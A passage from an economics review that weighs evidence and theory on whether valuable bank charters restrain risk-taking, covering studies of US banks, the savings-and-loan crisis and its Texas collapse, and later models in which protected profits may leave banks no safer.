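Over the whole period, companies with higher estimated charter values had more capital, fewer bad loans and steadier share prices in all three size groups. They also had a lower estimated chance of failure, except among the largest companies, where the relationship was not significant. Furlong and Kwan measured capital at book value, so their result does not have the built-in link to charter value that comes from measuring capital at market value.

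Furlong and Kwan's design is weaker than Keeley's in one way, because it doesn't use branching laws to estimate charter value. Efficiency has the strongest and most consistent effect on their estimate. Good managers run efficient banks and probably also choose better borrowers, so their banks would have valuable charters and few bad loans even if fear of losing the charter had no effect on risk-taking. Furlong and Kwan got similar results using each company's charter value from an earlier period, but investors can often see bad loans coming before the accounts show them, so the earlier value may already reflect those loans.

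They also left out insolvent companies and those whose shares were worth less than a tenth of book value. These companies had the least left to lose, so under the hypothesis they were the most likely to gamble. Leaving them out probably made the measured effect of charter value smaller.

### Why the relationship faded

When Furlong and Kwan repeated the comparison for each quarter, the relationship changed a lot over time. Among large companies, higher charter value went with more capital only until about 1995. Small companies with higher charter values continued to hold more capital, though the difference shrank. The link between charter value and bad loans was strong in all three groups until about 1995 and then largely disappeared, though a weaker link returned among small and medium-sized companies in the last few years of the data. For the largest companies, higher charter value went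 with a lower chance of failure until 1992, had no link with it from then until 1999, and went with a slightly higher chance afterwards.

If Keeley was right, the effect should have been stronger in these years, because measured charter values were rising. Furlong and Kwan estimate that large companies' charter values settled around a level about three times as high in 1992–1999 as in 1986–1991, and other companies' around a level about twice as high. By 2003, the shares of nearly every company in their sample were worth more than book value. The failure of weak banks explains little of the recovery, since the companies that survived to 1993 had looked much like the rest in 1990.

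Furlong and Kwan's explanation is that banks had much more capital by then. In 1991 Congress required the FDIC to step in earlier when a bank's capital ran low and to charge riskier banks more for deposit insurance, and international rules began to tie required capital to the riskiness of a bank's assets. When Furlong and Kwan wrote, 97 percent of US banks met the regulators' definition of well capitalised. A bank with plenty of capital is unlikely to fail if it takes slightly more risk, so the value of its charter has little effect on how much risk it takes.

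Their model is a version of Marcus's. With their assumptions of a 4 percent interest rate and 5 percent asset volatility, the charter's influence on risk-taking fades quickly as the bank's capital rises. For a bank that owes $100 in a year's time and has a charter worth $20, raising asset volatility from 5 to 6 percent costs the owners about 65 cents if the bank has $103 of assets, but only about 2 cents if it has $115. The better-capitalised bank therefore has almost no reason to avoid a small increase in risk, even though its charter is just as valuable. A large increase would still put the charter in danger, so the hypothesis still predicts that the bank would avoid one.

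The explanation fits the dates, but it makes the hypothesis harder to disprove, since the theory now predicts no relationship among strong banks. It also doesn't separate the effect of capital from those of other changes in the same years. Supervisors paid more attention to how banks managed risk, and some studies found that investors in uninsured bank debt had become more sensitive to risk. Either change could have reduced gambling at banks with less valuable charters, bringing their risk-taking closer to that of banks with more valuable ones.

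Alternatively, q may have stopped measuring protection from competition. Congress opened the way to nationwide branching in 1994, and the interstate mergers it allowed began in 1997, so entry was becoming easier while q was rising. In their 2006 paper, Furlong and Kwan attribute much of the rise to greater efficiency and a good economy. Like Keeley, they found that ordinary deposit accounts contributed to charter value, but they also found that this contribution had not grown even though mergers had left far fewer banks. For the very largest companies, income from fees and trading mattered more and more.

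Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011) conclude in *Charter Value, Tobin's Q and Bank Risk During the Subprime Financial Crisis* that q can be used to rank banks by charter value but not to measure how much a charter is worth. They argue that charter values had been falling over time, and that this contributed to the risk-taking before the 2008 crisis. Furlong and Kwan, using nearly the same measure, concluded that charter values had risen permanently. They can't both be right about the 1990s, and which conclusion is right matters for the earlier period too.

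If q is good only for ranking banks, comparing banks in the same year is still informative. The fall in average q during the 1970s, which Keeley's explanation of the 1980s depends on, is much less informative. Interest rates rose over that decade, which lowered the market value of old fixed-rate loans but not their book value, so average q could have fallen even if no bank had faced a new competitor. This objection applies less to Keeley's finding on branching within states, because interest rates rose both in the states that kept their limits and in those that relaxed them.

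## Did the savings-and-loan failures follow from charters losing their value?

Rising interest rates were especially dangerous for savings-and-loans because, by the late 1970s, more than 80 percent of their assets were in long-term, fixed-rate mortgages made when rates were lower. Most of the industry had already lost its capital by the time Congress and the regulators let in more competition. Many savings-and-loans then took large risks and failed, which seems to fit the charter value hypothesis, but owners who have lost their capital have a reason to gamble even without new competitors.

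### Losses before the new competitors

Thrifts borrowed from depositors for short periods and lent to home buyers for decades, which was profitable while interest rates stayed fairly steady. In the late 1970s market rates rose well above the legal ceilings on deposit rates. Savers moved their money to Treasury bills and to money market mutual funds, which invest in short-term debt and pay market rates. As Brewer and Mondschean explain in *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s* (1992), regulators responded in November 1978 by letting thrifts offer a six-month certificate with a rate tied to the Treasury bill rate. This slowed the withdrawals, but thrifts were now paying market rates for money they had already lent at lower rates.

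In an example from the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* (1997), an 8 percent mortgage for $100,000 might have been worth only $80,000 when rates were high. The thrift still owed its depositors the full $100,000. Under accounting rules, it did not have to record the loss unless it sold the loan, so its books could show capital that no longer existed. At market prices, about two thirds of all thrifts were insolvent in 1981 and 1982, according to Brewer and Mondschean.

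The table uses FDIC figures, which count a thrift as insolvent if its debts exceeded the book value of its tangible assets and do not count mergers as failures.

| Year | Thrifts at year end | Industry profit ($ billion) | Insolvent thrifts | New charters | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3,993 | 0.8 | 43 | 68 | 11 |
| 1981 | 3,751 | −4.6 | 112 | 25 | 34 |
| 1982 | 3,287 | −4.1 | 415 | 26 | 73 |
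| 1983 | 3,146 | 1.9 | 515 | 47 | 51 |
| 1984 | 3,136 | 1.0 | 695 | 133 | 26 |
| 1985 | 3,246 | 3.7 | 705 | 88 | 54 |
| 1986 | 3,220 | 0.1 | 672 | 27 | 65 |

From 1980 to 1982, 118 thrifts failed and regulators arranged mergers for another 259. Only 143 had failed in the previous 45 years. The industry's tangible capital fell from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent. New thrifts can't have contributed much to this, because only 119 opened in those three years, while failures and mergers eliminated far more.

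### What Congress and the regulators changed

Congress responded with two laws. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates, the last of which, on savings deposits, ended in March 1986. It also raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and gave federally chartered thrifts more freedom to lend for property development. The Garn–St Germain Depository Institutions Act of 1982 removed the limit on how much a thrift could lend relative to a property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project. California, Florida and Texas gave the thrifts they chartered some of the widest powers in the country.

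The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, also relaxed its capital rules. It cut the minimum from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. A new thrift had twenty years to reach the minimum, and the Board calculated the requirement from average deposits over five years, so a fast-growing thrift needed very little capital. The owners of a new thrift could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year, or about 15 cents of their own money for every $100 of assets.

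Accounting rules made weak thrifts look stronger. A healthy thrift that took over one with mortgages worth $80,000 and deposits of $100,000 could record the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 it could write off the goodwill over up to 40 years but count the $20,000 discount on the mortgages as income over about ten. The merger therefore raised its reported profits for years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67 percent of the industry's capital as the Board measured it.

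At the end of 1982, the 415 insolvent thrifts had $220 billion of assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. Their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion, and the Reagan administration opposed spending government money on the problem. Many officials also expected the losses to disappear when interest rates fell. Rates did fall, and many traditional thrifts made profits again in 1983. But insolvent thrifts still held 35 percent of the industry's assets that year, and the Board let them grow along with the rest.

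Thrifts' total assets grew by 56 percent from the end of 1982 to the end of 1985, more than twice as fast as banks' assets. Much of the money came through brokers, who gathered deposits from across the country and placed them in large bundles with thrifts that paid high rates. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of the industry's assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986. Supervision weakened at the same time, especially in the Southwest. When the Board moved its regional office from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, only three quarters of the staff went with it, and examinations in the region fell by a third.

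### The property collapse and the cost

Oil prices collapsed in 1986. Texas lost 44 percent of its jobs in oil production and 25 percent of its industrial jobs. A federal tax law passed the same year made property a less attractive investment. Office buildings in the Southwest lost about 30 percent of their value between 1985 and 1987, and by the end of 1987 house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent below their 1984 level. Thrifts that had lent to developers now owned half-finished projects or loans that nobody could repay, and by the end of 1986 the FSLIC was insolvent as well. In 1989 Congress abolished it and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with the failed thrifts.

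Curry and Shibut, in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), count 1,043 thrifts, with $519 billion of assets, that failed from 1986 to 1995. They put the cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry the rest. Some estimates reached $500 billion, partly because they added decades of interest on the money the government borrowed. Curry and Shibut exclude this interest because it is a cost of paying later rather than an additional loss. The FDIC lists another 249 failures from 1980 to 1985, at an estimated cost of about $12 billion.

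Curry and Shibut list ten causes that researchers have proposed. They list excessive chartering of new thrifts and the end of deposit-rate ceilings separately. The other eight are interest rates, lower capital requirements, wider lending powers, too few examiners, brokered deposits, regional recessions, tax changes and delays in closing insolvent thrifts. Curry and Shibut don't estimate how much each cause contributed.

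### Gan's test in Texas

Gan used the Texas collapse to test whether competition reduced charter value and whether lower charter value led thrifts to take more risk. Texas suited the test in several ways. The shock came from outside the industry and wiped out current profits, with the average return on assets falling from 0.22 percent in 1984 to −0.22 percent in 1986. Texas law let thrifts take almost any risk, so the wider powers can't easily explain why some gambled and others didn't. Thrifts also competed mostly with others nearby, since for many years they could lend only within 50 miles of their home offices.

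Only five Texas thrifts had publicly traded shares, so Gan used 1984 profitability instead of Tobin's q. Gan calculated it as earnings before extraordinary items divided by assets for 259 thrifts (187 urban and 72 rural). The first test compared profitability with the number of thrifts in the same town, controlling for earlier profits, size, loans, cash, type of charter, ownership, and local income and population.

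Thrifts in towns with more thrifts were less profitable. Among urban thrifts, the estimate implies that adding a second thrift to a town with only one lowers the return on assets by about 0.7 percentage points, which is large compared with an average return of 0.22 percent. But all the factors together explain only about 6 percent of the variation in urban thrifts' profitability. The relationship was not statistically significant among rural thrifts, probably because 85 percent of them were the only thrift in town.

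Gan considered whether the most efficient thrifts had driven out their rivals, so that high profits caused the lack of competition. That seems unlikely, because most thrifts with no rival in town were small, with assets below $100 million. Higher profits might also have attracted new thrifts, but this would have made the measured effect of competition smaller than the true effect.

For the second link, Gan needed to measure the risks managers chose, not the losses that happened to them. One measure was direct investment in property as a share of assets. A thrift would typically put a token sum, perhaps $1,000, into a partnership with a developer, then lend the partnership much more to buy and develop land, so a small investment could go with a large amount of risky lending. The other measure was brokered deposits, because thrifts paid high rates for them and so had to find assets with high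 returns.

Between 1984 and 1987, urban thrifts in Texas raised their direct property investment from 1.0 to 2.7 percent of assets and their brokered deposits from 4.4 to 8.7 percent. Thrifts in the rest of the country barely changed on either measure. Rural thrifts in Texas kept their direct property investment at 0.9 percent, probably because developers had overbuilt mainly in the cities.

Gan then tested the "bang-bang" prediction that a severe shock pushes banks towards either very low or very high risk. In Texas, the gap in brokered deposits between thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from about 12 percent of assets to 24 percent, while elsewhere it stayed at about 3 percent. Much of the widening came from thrifts that took more risk. The median urban thrift increased both of its risk measures. It had only 0.1 percent of its assets in direct property investment in 1984, so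 it had almost none to cut. The evidence that thrifts with good prospects became very safe is weaker.

Gan scored each thrift 0 if it had reduced its risk by 1987, 1 if it had increased it and 2 if it had failed. Urban thrifts had higher scores if the number of rivals and the other factors predicted low profitability in 1984. A thrift whose predicted return on assets was one percentage point lower scored about 0.24 higher on direct property investment. The result for brokered deposits was in the same direction but weaker. Mutual thrifts, which belong to their customers rather than to shareholders, were less likely to increase their brokered deposits, as one would expect if shareholders gain from gambling.

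### Why compare the change in slope?

Gan's last test measured how the relationship between profitability and risk changed during the crisis. Errors in the data that distort this relationship equally before and after the shock don't affect the measured change. Suppose a return on assets one percentage point lower actually goes with 0.2 points more risky investment before the shock and 0.8 points more after it, and errors add 0.3 to both figures. The researcher would estimate 0.5 and 1.1, which are both too high, but would still get the correct difference of 0.6.

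Gan used data on 178 urban thrifts from 1984 to 1989. In 1986 and 1987, a thrift with a predicted return one point lower had about an extra 0.6 percent of its assets in direct property investment, compared with what the relationship in other years would suggest. This is close to the figure in the example. For brokered deposits, the change was statistically significant only after Gan allowed for how much each thrift had borrowed, and then only at the weaker 10 percent level.

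Outside those two years, Gan found no significant relationship between profitability and risk. Gan argues that measurement problems hide the relationship in ordinary times. Alternatively, charter value may affect risk only after a shock has wiped out current profits, which would make protection from competition less useful as a safeguard in normal times.

The errors may also have changed with the shock, in which case they would not cancel out. Gan used population density, local income and the number of rivals to predict each thrift's profitability, and assumed that these factors had no other effect on risk. But thrifts with many rivals were mostly in large towns, where developers had probably built too much and had more projects for thrifts to invest in. If so, the slope would have steepened even if owners had ignored the value of their charters. Comparing each thrift with itself over time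 removes permanent differences between towns, but not differences in how hard the collapse hit them.

Profitability in 1984 is also a poor measure of charter value. It covers only one year, so it doesn't capture how long owners expected their profits to last or how much of those profits they would lose if the thrift failed. High profitability may even be a sign of gambling, because the accounting rules let fast-growing thrifts report good returns on development loans before anyone knew whether the borrowers could repay. Using predicted profitability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if thrifts with more rivals also made more of these loans.

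Twenty-six of the thrifts, about 10 percent, failed between 1984 and 1987, and their predicted profitability had been about the same as that of the survivors. Five of the 14 largest failed. Gan suggests that low charter value did not predict failure because regulators left many insolvent thrifts open. That is plausible, but the study still links competition to risk-taking and not to the failures that the public paid for.

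### Was there any charter value left to protect?

*FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (Thomson, 1987) divides the value of a thrift's charter into five parts: rents, subsidised federal loans, the deposit guarantee, long-standing customers who are cheaper to serve than new ones, and expertise in particular kinds of business. The guarantee includes the chance that regulators will be lenient. Only the rents depend directly on keeping competitors out. Thomson tried to measure how much the guarantee contributed, using 43 thrifts with traded shares over ten quarters from early 1984 to mid-1986. He split the value of their shares into a part that varied with the capital on their books and a remainder that he attributed to the charter. The remainder was between 10 and 35 percent of the shares' value, although in half of the quarters it could have been zero.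 He then added three rough measures of how likely regulators were to leave a thrift open: how easily it could raise cash, how far it had moved away from mortgages, and its ratio of capital to assets. With these included, the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every quarter.

If Thomson is right, investors valued these charters largely because they expected leniency, and competition had left few rents to protect. But his test is weak because only the capital ratio consistently behaved as he expected, and investors may prefer thrifts with more capital simply because they are sounder. The sample also covers some of the largest thrifts, which needed leniency less than most.

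Thomson's example of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California is more persuasive. At the end of March 1985, its shares were worth $19.2 million, although its tangible book equity was minus $58.1 million. The Bank Board took control about a month later, and by June 1986 the reported figure was minus $540 million, even though interest rates had fallen. Thomson argues that the shares had value because the owners might keep the future profits of a thrift that should already have been closed.

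### Did investors see the gambling at the time?

Brewer and Mondschean checked whether uninsured depositors recognised the risks before the losses appeared. For 75 thrifts with traded shares from 1987 to 1989, they compared the interest rate on deposits above $100,000 with the thrift's investments. Depositors demanded higher rates from thrifts that held more land-development loans or junk bonds, which are high-interest bonds from companies with a high risk of default. They did so for junk bonds even before junk bond prices fell in 1989.

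Shareholders responded differently. When thrifts with capital below 3 percent of assets bought junk bonds, their share prices rose, but purchases by better-capitalised thrifts had no significant effect. An earlier study by Brewer of 63 thrifts from 1981 to 1987 found the same pattern when weak thrifts moved from home mortgages into commercial property, land development and business or consumer loans. Although depositors expected to lose from the extra risk, the owners of weak thrifts expected to gain, as they would if the insurer bore most of the losses.

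Brewer and Mondschean conclude that thrifts exploited their deposit insurance, and that neither bad luck nor delay in closing them explains the whole crisis. Their results support the argument that owners with little to lose will gamble. They don't show that competition had left these owners with little to lose, since the thrifts that Brewer classed as risky in 1987 already had much less capital at market prices in 1984.

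The results also cast some doubt on Gan's use of direct property investment as a measure of risk. Among the 75 thrifts, those with more of it had steadier share prices. But Gan cites several studies of failed thrifts that strongly linked these investments to failure and to high costs for the insurer. Texas, where the investments came with large development loans, may differ from the rest of the country.

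### How much can the loss of entry protection explain?

New charters came too late to explain the first losses, and Gan's estimates suggest they added only modestly to the gambling in Texas. If a second thrift in town lowers the return on assets by 0.7 points, and each point lost adds 0.6 points of direct property investment, the new rival adds about 0.4 points. Urban thrifts increased this investment by 1.7 points on average, so one new rival would explain about a quarter of the rise. But most towns did not gain a rival. Gan's sample had 259 thrifts in 1984, and Texas had 279 at the end of 1987. If the two counts are comparable and the 20 extra thrifts all opened in different towns, they would have reached only about one in eight of the 160 towns in the study.

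This calculation covers only the effect on thrifts that were already open. Looser chartering also changed who owned thrifts. Before the 1980s, regulators granted charters based on community need, but under the Reagan administration the Bank Board approved any application with competent managers and a sound business plan. In 1982 it also dropped a rule requiring federally chartered thrifts with shareholders to have at least 400. The new owners included dentists with no experience running a financial institution and property developers with serious conflicts of interest. The FDIC counts 492 new thrifts from 1980 to 1986, although the yearly figures in its table add up to only 414. Gan notes that the Texas thrifts that opened between 1984 and 1987 took significantly more risk on average than the others.

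Stricter chartering might have prevented some losses by keeping out owners who had put in little money, whether or not it protected thrifts' profits. A higher capital requirement for new thrifts would have done much the same. Some of the new owners committed fraud, and a valuable charter does little to deter an owner who intends to take the money and leave.

The end of the deposit-rate ceilings raised thrifts' costs earlier and by more than new charters did. But it's hard to blame the losses of 1981 and 1982 on Congress's decision to remove the ceilings. Savers were already moving their money to money market funds, and if the ceilings had stayed, thrifts would have had to replace those deposits by borrowing at market rates or selling old mortgages at a loss. Stricter chartering could not have kept the funds out either, because they did not need a bank charter.

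The crisis itself caused some of the later fall in charter values. Insolvent thrifts bid up deposit rates to attract money for new investments, which raised costs for banks and careful thrifts. In early 1989 Texas thrifts were still paying as much as 1.5 percentage points more than the national average for brokered deposits. Closing the insolvent thrifts would have protected the profits of the others without limiting entry.

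Brewer and Mondschean cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that more than half of the $127 billion cost of resolving thrifts from 1980 to 1990 came from not closing them in the year they first became insolvent on their books. Interest-rate losses, regional recessions, wider powers, fraud and competition must account for the rest. Competition may also have added to the cost of delay, because more valuable charters might have discouraged some of the gambling that made delay so expensive. But forbearance weakens a thrift's incentive to avoid such gambling, whatever its charter is worth. On this evidence, the loss of entry protection was probably a minor cause of the savings-and-loan crisis, and mattered most in the mid-1980s, when regulators chartered new thrifts with little capital and had too few examiners to supervise them.

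## Why might protected profits leave banks no safer, or less safe?

In the model of Hellmann and colleagues, competition changes only what a bank pays its depositors, and the owners alone decide how much risk to take. Around 2000, economists began to drop these simplifications. Protected profits make banks riskier in some of the newer models, and safer in others for reasons other than the owners' fear of losing the charter.

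### Borrowers can gamble too

A bank with little competition can pay its depositors less and charge its borrowers more. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (De Nicolo and Boyd, 2003) argued that earlier models had missed how borrowers respond to higher rates. A firm that borrows from a bank has the same reason to gamble as a bank with insured deposits, because the lender bears most of the loss if a project fails.

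Suppose a builder borrows $100 and puts in no money of his own (the figures are invented). A safe project returns $120 for certain. A risky one returns $123 four times out of five and otherwise nothing, which averages $98.40. If the bank charges 6 percent, the builder keeps $14 from the safe project and expects $13.60 from the risky one, so he builds the safe one. If it charges 10 percent, he keeps $10 from the safe project and expects $10.40 from the risky one, so he builds the risky one. The higher rate reduces his expected profit more on the safe project because he always has to pay the interest on that loan.

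In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló conclude that banks can become riskier as their markets become more concentrated. In the paper's 2003 version, they complained that the older theory had led regulators and central bankers to view competition less favourably and to encourage mergers when banks were in trouble.

The older models assume that the bank chooses its own risk. Boyd and De Nicolò let the borrowers choose it instead, which goes too far, because a real bank can turn applicants away, demand collateral or watch how a borrower spends the money. Wagner showed in 2010 that their result may reverse when banks control loan risk as well. For example, a bank that earns less on each loan might respond to safer borrowers by looking for riskier ones. *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2006) gives the bank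 a little more control by letting it hold bonds as well as loans.

A defender can also reply that not all borrowers behave like the builder. A property developer can easily switch to a riskier project, but a family with a fixed-rate mortgage has much less room to take more risk. The argument therefore applies better to the Texas savings-and-loans of 1985, which lent to developers, than to the same institutions ten years earlier.

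### When good loans pay for bad ones

Corbae and Levine (2019) point out in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* that in Boyd and de Nicoló's model, a bank's loans all succeed or all fail together. Normally only some borrowers default in a given year, and interest from the others helps cover the loss. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2008) allowed for this in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* When competition lowers loan rates, fewer borrowers default, but the bank also collects less from those who pay.

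A hypothetical bank has $100 of loans, $100 of deposits on which it pays 4 percent, and no capital. When a borrower defaults, the bank recovers half of the loan. If it charges 10 percent on loans, it receives $110 when everyone repays and owes depositors $104, so it can lose $6 without failing. Each 1 percent of loans that default costs it 60 cents, because it recovers only 50 cents of the $1.10 it was owed. It therefore survives defaults of up to 10 percent. If it charges 8 percent, it can lose only $4, each 1 percent of loans that default costs it 58 cents, and it survives defaults of up to 6.9 percent.

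Suppose the lower rate reduces expected defaults from 3 percent to 2.5 percent. The average loan is now safer, but the bank can survive defaults at only 2.8 times the expected rate, down from 3.3 times.

The bank's chance of failing depends on how far borrowers get into trouble at the same time. Under a standard formula for loan portfolios, with a correlation of 0.2 between borrowers' fortunes, its chance of failing within a year rises from 5 percent to 7.8 percent. The lower rate would have to cut expected defaults to just under 2 percent to leave the bank as safe as before.

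The table extends the example to other loan rates. The expected default rates are invented, and they rise faster when loans are already expensive.

| Loan rate | Expected defaults | Defaults the bank can survive | Chance of failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7.0% | 15.6% | 10.0% |
| 12% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| 6% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 18.5% |

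As competition pushes the loan rate down from 14 percent, the bank at first becomes safer, because borrowers default much less often. Below 10 percent, defaults hardly fall any further, and the shrinking margin on loans makes the bank less safe. Martinez-Miera and Repullo find that the relation between competition and failure generally has this U shape.

Whether a higher loan rate makes a bank safer depends on how strongly borrowers react to it. If expected defaults rose by only a quarter of a percentage point for each extra point of interest, the bank's chance of failure would be 3.7 percent at a loan rate of 12 percent and 2.9 percent at 14 percent. The bank would be safer the more it charged, so the argument for protecting its profits would hold.

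Even with the U shape, the charter value hypothesis could still hold in markets that are already competitive, where new competitors would make banks riskier. But a regulator would have to know which markets those are. Most of the rural Texas thrifts that Gan studied had no rival in town, while many urban ones had several. A rule that kept new thrifts out of the whole state could have made the thrifts with no rivals riskier and those with several safer.

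### Careful banks that fail more often

Hellmann and colleagues assume that a gamble either pays off or returns nothing. If it returns nothing, the bank fails however little it pays its depositors, so a wide margin gives no protection. In *Competition and risk taking in banking*, Arping (2019) lets the return take any value within a range, so a bank with a wide margin can survive a poor year that would bankrupt a bank with a thin one.

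*Does Competition Make Banks More Risk-Seeking?* (Arping 2014), the working-paper version, sets out the model in detail. Depositors can move their money to a money market fund, but moving it takes some trouble, so the bank can pay them less. Competition increases when moving becomes easier. The bank also decides how carefully to monitor its loans, which takes effort but raises their returns.

More competition affects how carefully a bank monitors its loans in three ways. First, the bank owes its depositors more, so the insurer bears more of any loss and the owners gain less from careful monitoring. Second, the charter is worth less. Both effects make the bank less careful, as in the older models. The third effect makes it more careful, because a thinner margin brings the bank closer to failure, where careful monitoring does more to keep it open.

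In Arping's model, if better monitoring raises returns by a tenth, it reduces the chance of failure by one eleventh. For a protected bank with a 5 percent chance of failing, that is a reduction of about 0.45 percentage points. If its charter is worth $30, the monitoring protects about 14 cents of expected value. Now suppose competition raises the chance of failure to 10 percent and lowers the charter's value to $20. The same monitoring then reduces the chance of failure by 0.9 points and protects about 18 cents, so the bank has more reason to monitor its loans. If the charter's value had fallen to $10, the monitoring would protect only 9 cents. (The example leaves out the effect of owing depositors more.)

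Which effect is largest depends on how much capital the bank has. Arping shows that competition makes banks with very little debt more careful but may make weaker banks more reckless.

In this model, competition still makes banks more likely to fail, even when it makes them monitor more carefully. A protected bank relaxes its monitoring only because its wider margin has made it safer, and it would have no reason to relax if doing so left it in more danger than before. Banks' choices of capital add to the difference in risk, because banks with valuable charters hold as much capital as they can, while those in very competitive markets hold as little as the rules allow.

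Protected banks fail less often, which supports the case for entry limits. But this is mainly because they have wider margins and more capital, and they may still be lending carelessly. Arping warns that less competition can make banks more stable while lowering their lending standards, which may do harm that a count of failures doesn't capture.

Gan measured risk by what thrifts invested in, and Furlong and Kwan partly by banks' bad loans. If competition can make a bank's assets safer but the bank itself more fragile, as in the model, neither measure is a reliable guide to the chance of failure. A regulator who saw better loans after new banks opened could wrongly conclude that the existing banks had become safer.

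### Profits that pay for a bigger gamble

Three financial companies that had a great deal to lose still took risks that led to large losses. UBS, a Swiss bank, earned more than 30 percent a year on the capital it used for managing rich clients' money. In only two years before the 2008 crisis, it built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. It lost more than $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual, an American lender with a profitable business serving consumers and small firms, lost $22 billion on subprime mortgages and failed. The insurer AIG, one of only three US companies with the top credit rating, lost over $100 billion after selling insurance on securities backed by loans.

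Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu (2019), in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking*, explain these cases by dropping the assumption that a bank has a fixed amount to invest. In their model, a bank has a safe core business that cannot grow, because it depends on what the bank knows about its existing customers. The bank can also borrow more to make side investments in financial markets. Lenders limit how much they lend because the owners could otherwise gain more by taking some of the bank's assets for themselves than by running it properly. Owners of a more profitable bank gain more from running it properly, so lenders lend it more.

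Suppose a bank's owners could take 15 percent of its assets for themselves. Each bank has $100 of core business, financed by insured deposits. A safe side investment earns 2 percent. A risky one earns 10 percent nine times out of ten and otherwise loses everything. The lenders who finance the side investments are repaid before the depositors, so they charge no interest. These figures are invented, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

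| Profit from core business | Size of side investment | Profit if the investment is safe | Expected profit if it is risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | $20 | $18.40 | $18.00 |
| $22 | $20 | $22.40 | $21.60 |
| $22 | $80 | $23.60 | $27.00 |

With $20 of side investments, both banks prefer the safe one, and the more profitable bank prefers it by a wider margin. This agrees with Keeley. But the less profitable bank can borrow at most $20 for a gamble, while the more profitable one can borrow $80. With $80 to invest, its owners expect to gain more from the gamble than they lose by putting their core profits at risk. If the gamble fails, the side lenders take their $80 from the $122 that the core business returns, leaving $42 for depositors who are owed $100.

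In Martynova and colleagues' model, the bank can also work to make its core business succeed. The chance to gamble on the side makes it work harder, because a sound core business persuades lenders to finance the gamble. A bank can therefore lend carefully and trade recklessly, even if its bankers and traders agree about risk.

To illustrate the idea, Martynova and colleagues took US and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets in 2006 and plotted their profits in 1995–2000 against the change in their share values from the end of 2007 to the end of 2009. The more profitable banks had lost more, and the relation was steeper among those that had grown fastest from 2001 to 2006. They say this is not a formal test. Banks may also have been profitable in the 1990s because they already took more risk, though Martynova and colleagues consider this unlikely because of the long gap between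 the profits and the losses. They add that the profits of UBS and AIG came from the safer parts of their businesses.

Protected profits can still make banks more cautious if regulators limit total borrowing. In the example, the more profitable bank gambles only if its side investments exceed about $31, so a regulator who kept them below that would make its owners cautious again. Martynova and colleagues recommend such a limit. They find that more capital alone would not work, because capital, like profit, lets a bank borrow more. Protected profits would then be useful only alongside a borrowing limit. The 2008 cases also don't prove that owners knowingly risked their franchises, since the owners may have expected a rescue, or managers may have made the choice for them.

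### The reward for outliving a rival

When one bank fails, the others can take over its customers and face less competition. The basic model leaves this out because it keeps the number of rivals fixed. In *Last Bank Standing* (2001), Perotti and Suarez asked how owners would behave if they expected to profit from a rival's failure.

In the first worked example, the bank's owners refused a gamble with an even chance of closure only if the charter was worth more than 11. Suppose two such banks share a market, and a charter is worth 10 while both are open but 20 to a sole survivor. If a bank's rival is prudent, the rival will stay open, so the bank's own charter is worth only 10 and it gambles. If the rival gambles, it has an even chance of failing, so the bank's charter is worth 15 on average if the bank stays open. This is more than 11, so the bank is prudent.

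Each bank therefore does the opposite of what it expects the other to do, and at least one of them stays careful. If the survivor gained nothing from its rival's failure, both would gamble. The prospect of that gain discourages gambling even more if both banks would be gambling on the same property market, because a bank that joined in would usually fail when its rival did and so miss the chance to take its customers.

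Perotti and Suarez conclude that current concentration does not reduce speculative lending and may increase it. A bank with a large market share today can gamble with more money, and only the profits it expects later give it a reason to hold back. They recommend that regulators encourage solvent banks to take over failed ones. The published version, *Last bank standing* (2002), explains that this increases the survivors' rents. Regulators can let new banks in later, but doing so quickly makes the reward for surviving small, and waiting too long harms customers by limiting competition.

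This challenges the charter value hypothesis less than it seems to, because owners still limit their risks for fear of losing future rents. But it undermines the case for permanent entry limits, which protect careful and reckless banks alike.

Protected profits encourage caution only if they go to the careful banks. In *Survival of the Biggest*, Baron, Schularick and Zimmermann (2023) collected balance sheets for more than 11,000 banks in 17 advanced economies since 1870. They found that a country's five largest banks typically gained market share in a banking crisis, although they had tended to take more risk beforehand and their shareholders lost more. Small banks were more likely to fail or be absorbed by other banks. Bankers who know this history may see growth as a better way than caution to secure protected profits.

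### The quiet life

Protection may also lead managers to put less effort into running the firm well because they don't fear closure, an idea called the "quiet life" hypothesis. The basic model leaves this out because it assumes that owners run the bank and that the number of rivals doesn't affect a bank's costs or the quality of its loans.

Corbae and Levine describe how competition could push bank managers to screen borrowers better, monitor the projects they finance more closely and manage risk more carefully. A protected bank that neglects these things has higher costs and worse loans, which reduce its charter value. If protection brings in an extra $2 a year per $100 of deposits and poor management wastes $1.50, the owners have only 50 cents a year more to lose.

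Managers may also care less about the future than shareholders do. Suppose shareholders value a dollar received next year at 95 cents and the manager values it at 90. In Corbae and Levine's model, the manager then values a bank that never fails at half as much as the shareholders do. In the earlier example of a bank that paid 4 percent on deposits, these shareholders would want the safe asset, but the manager would choose the gamble.

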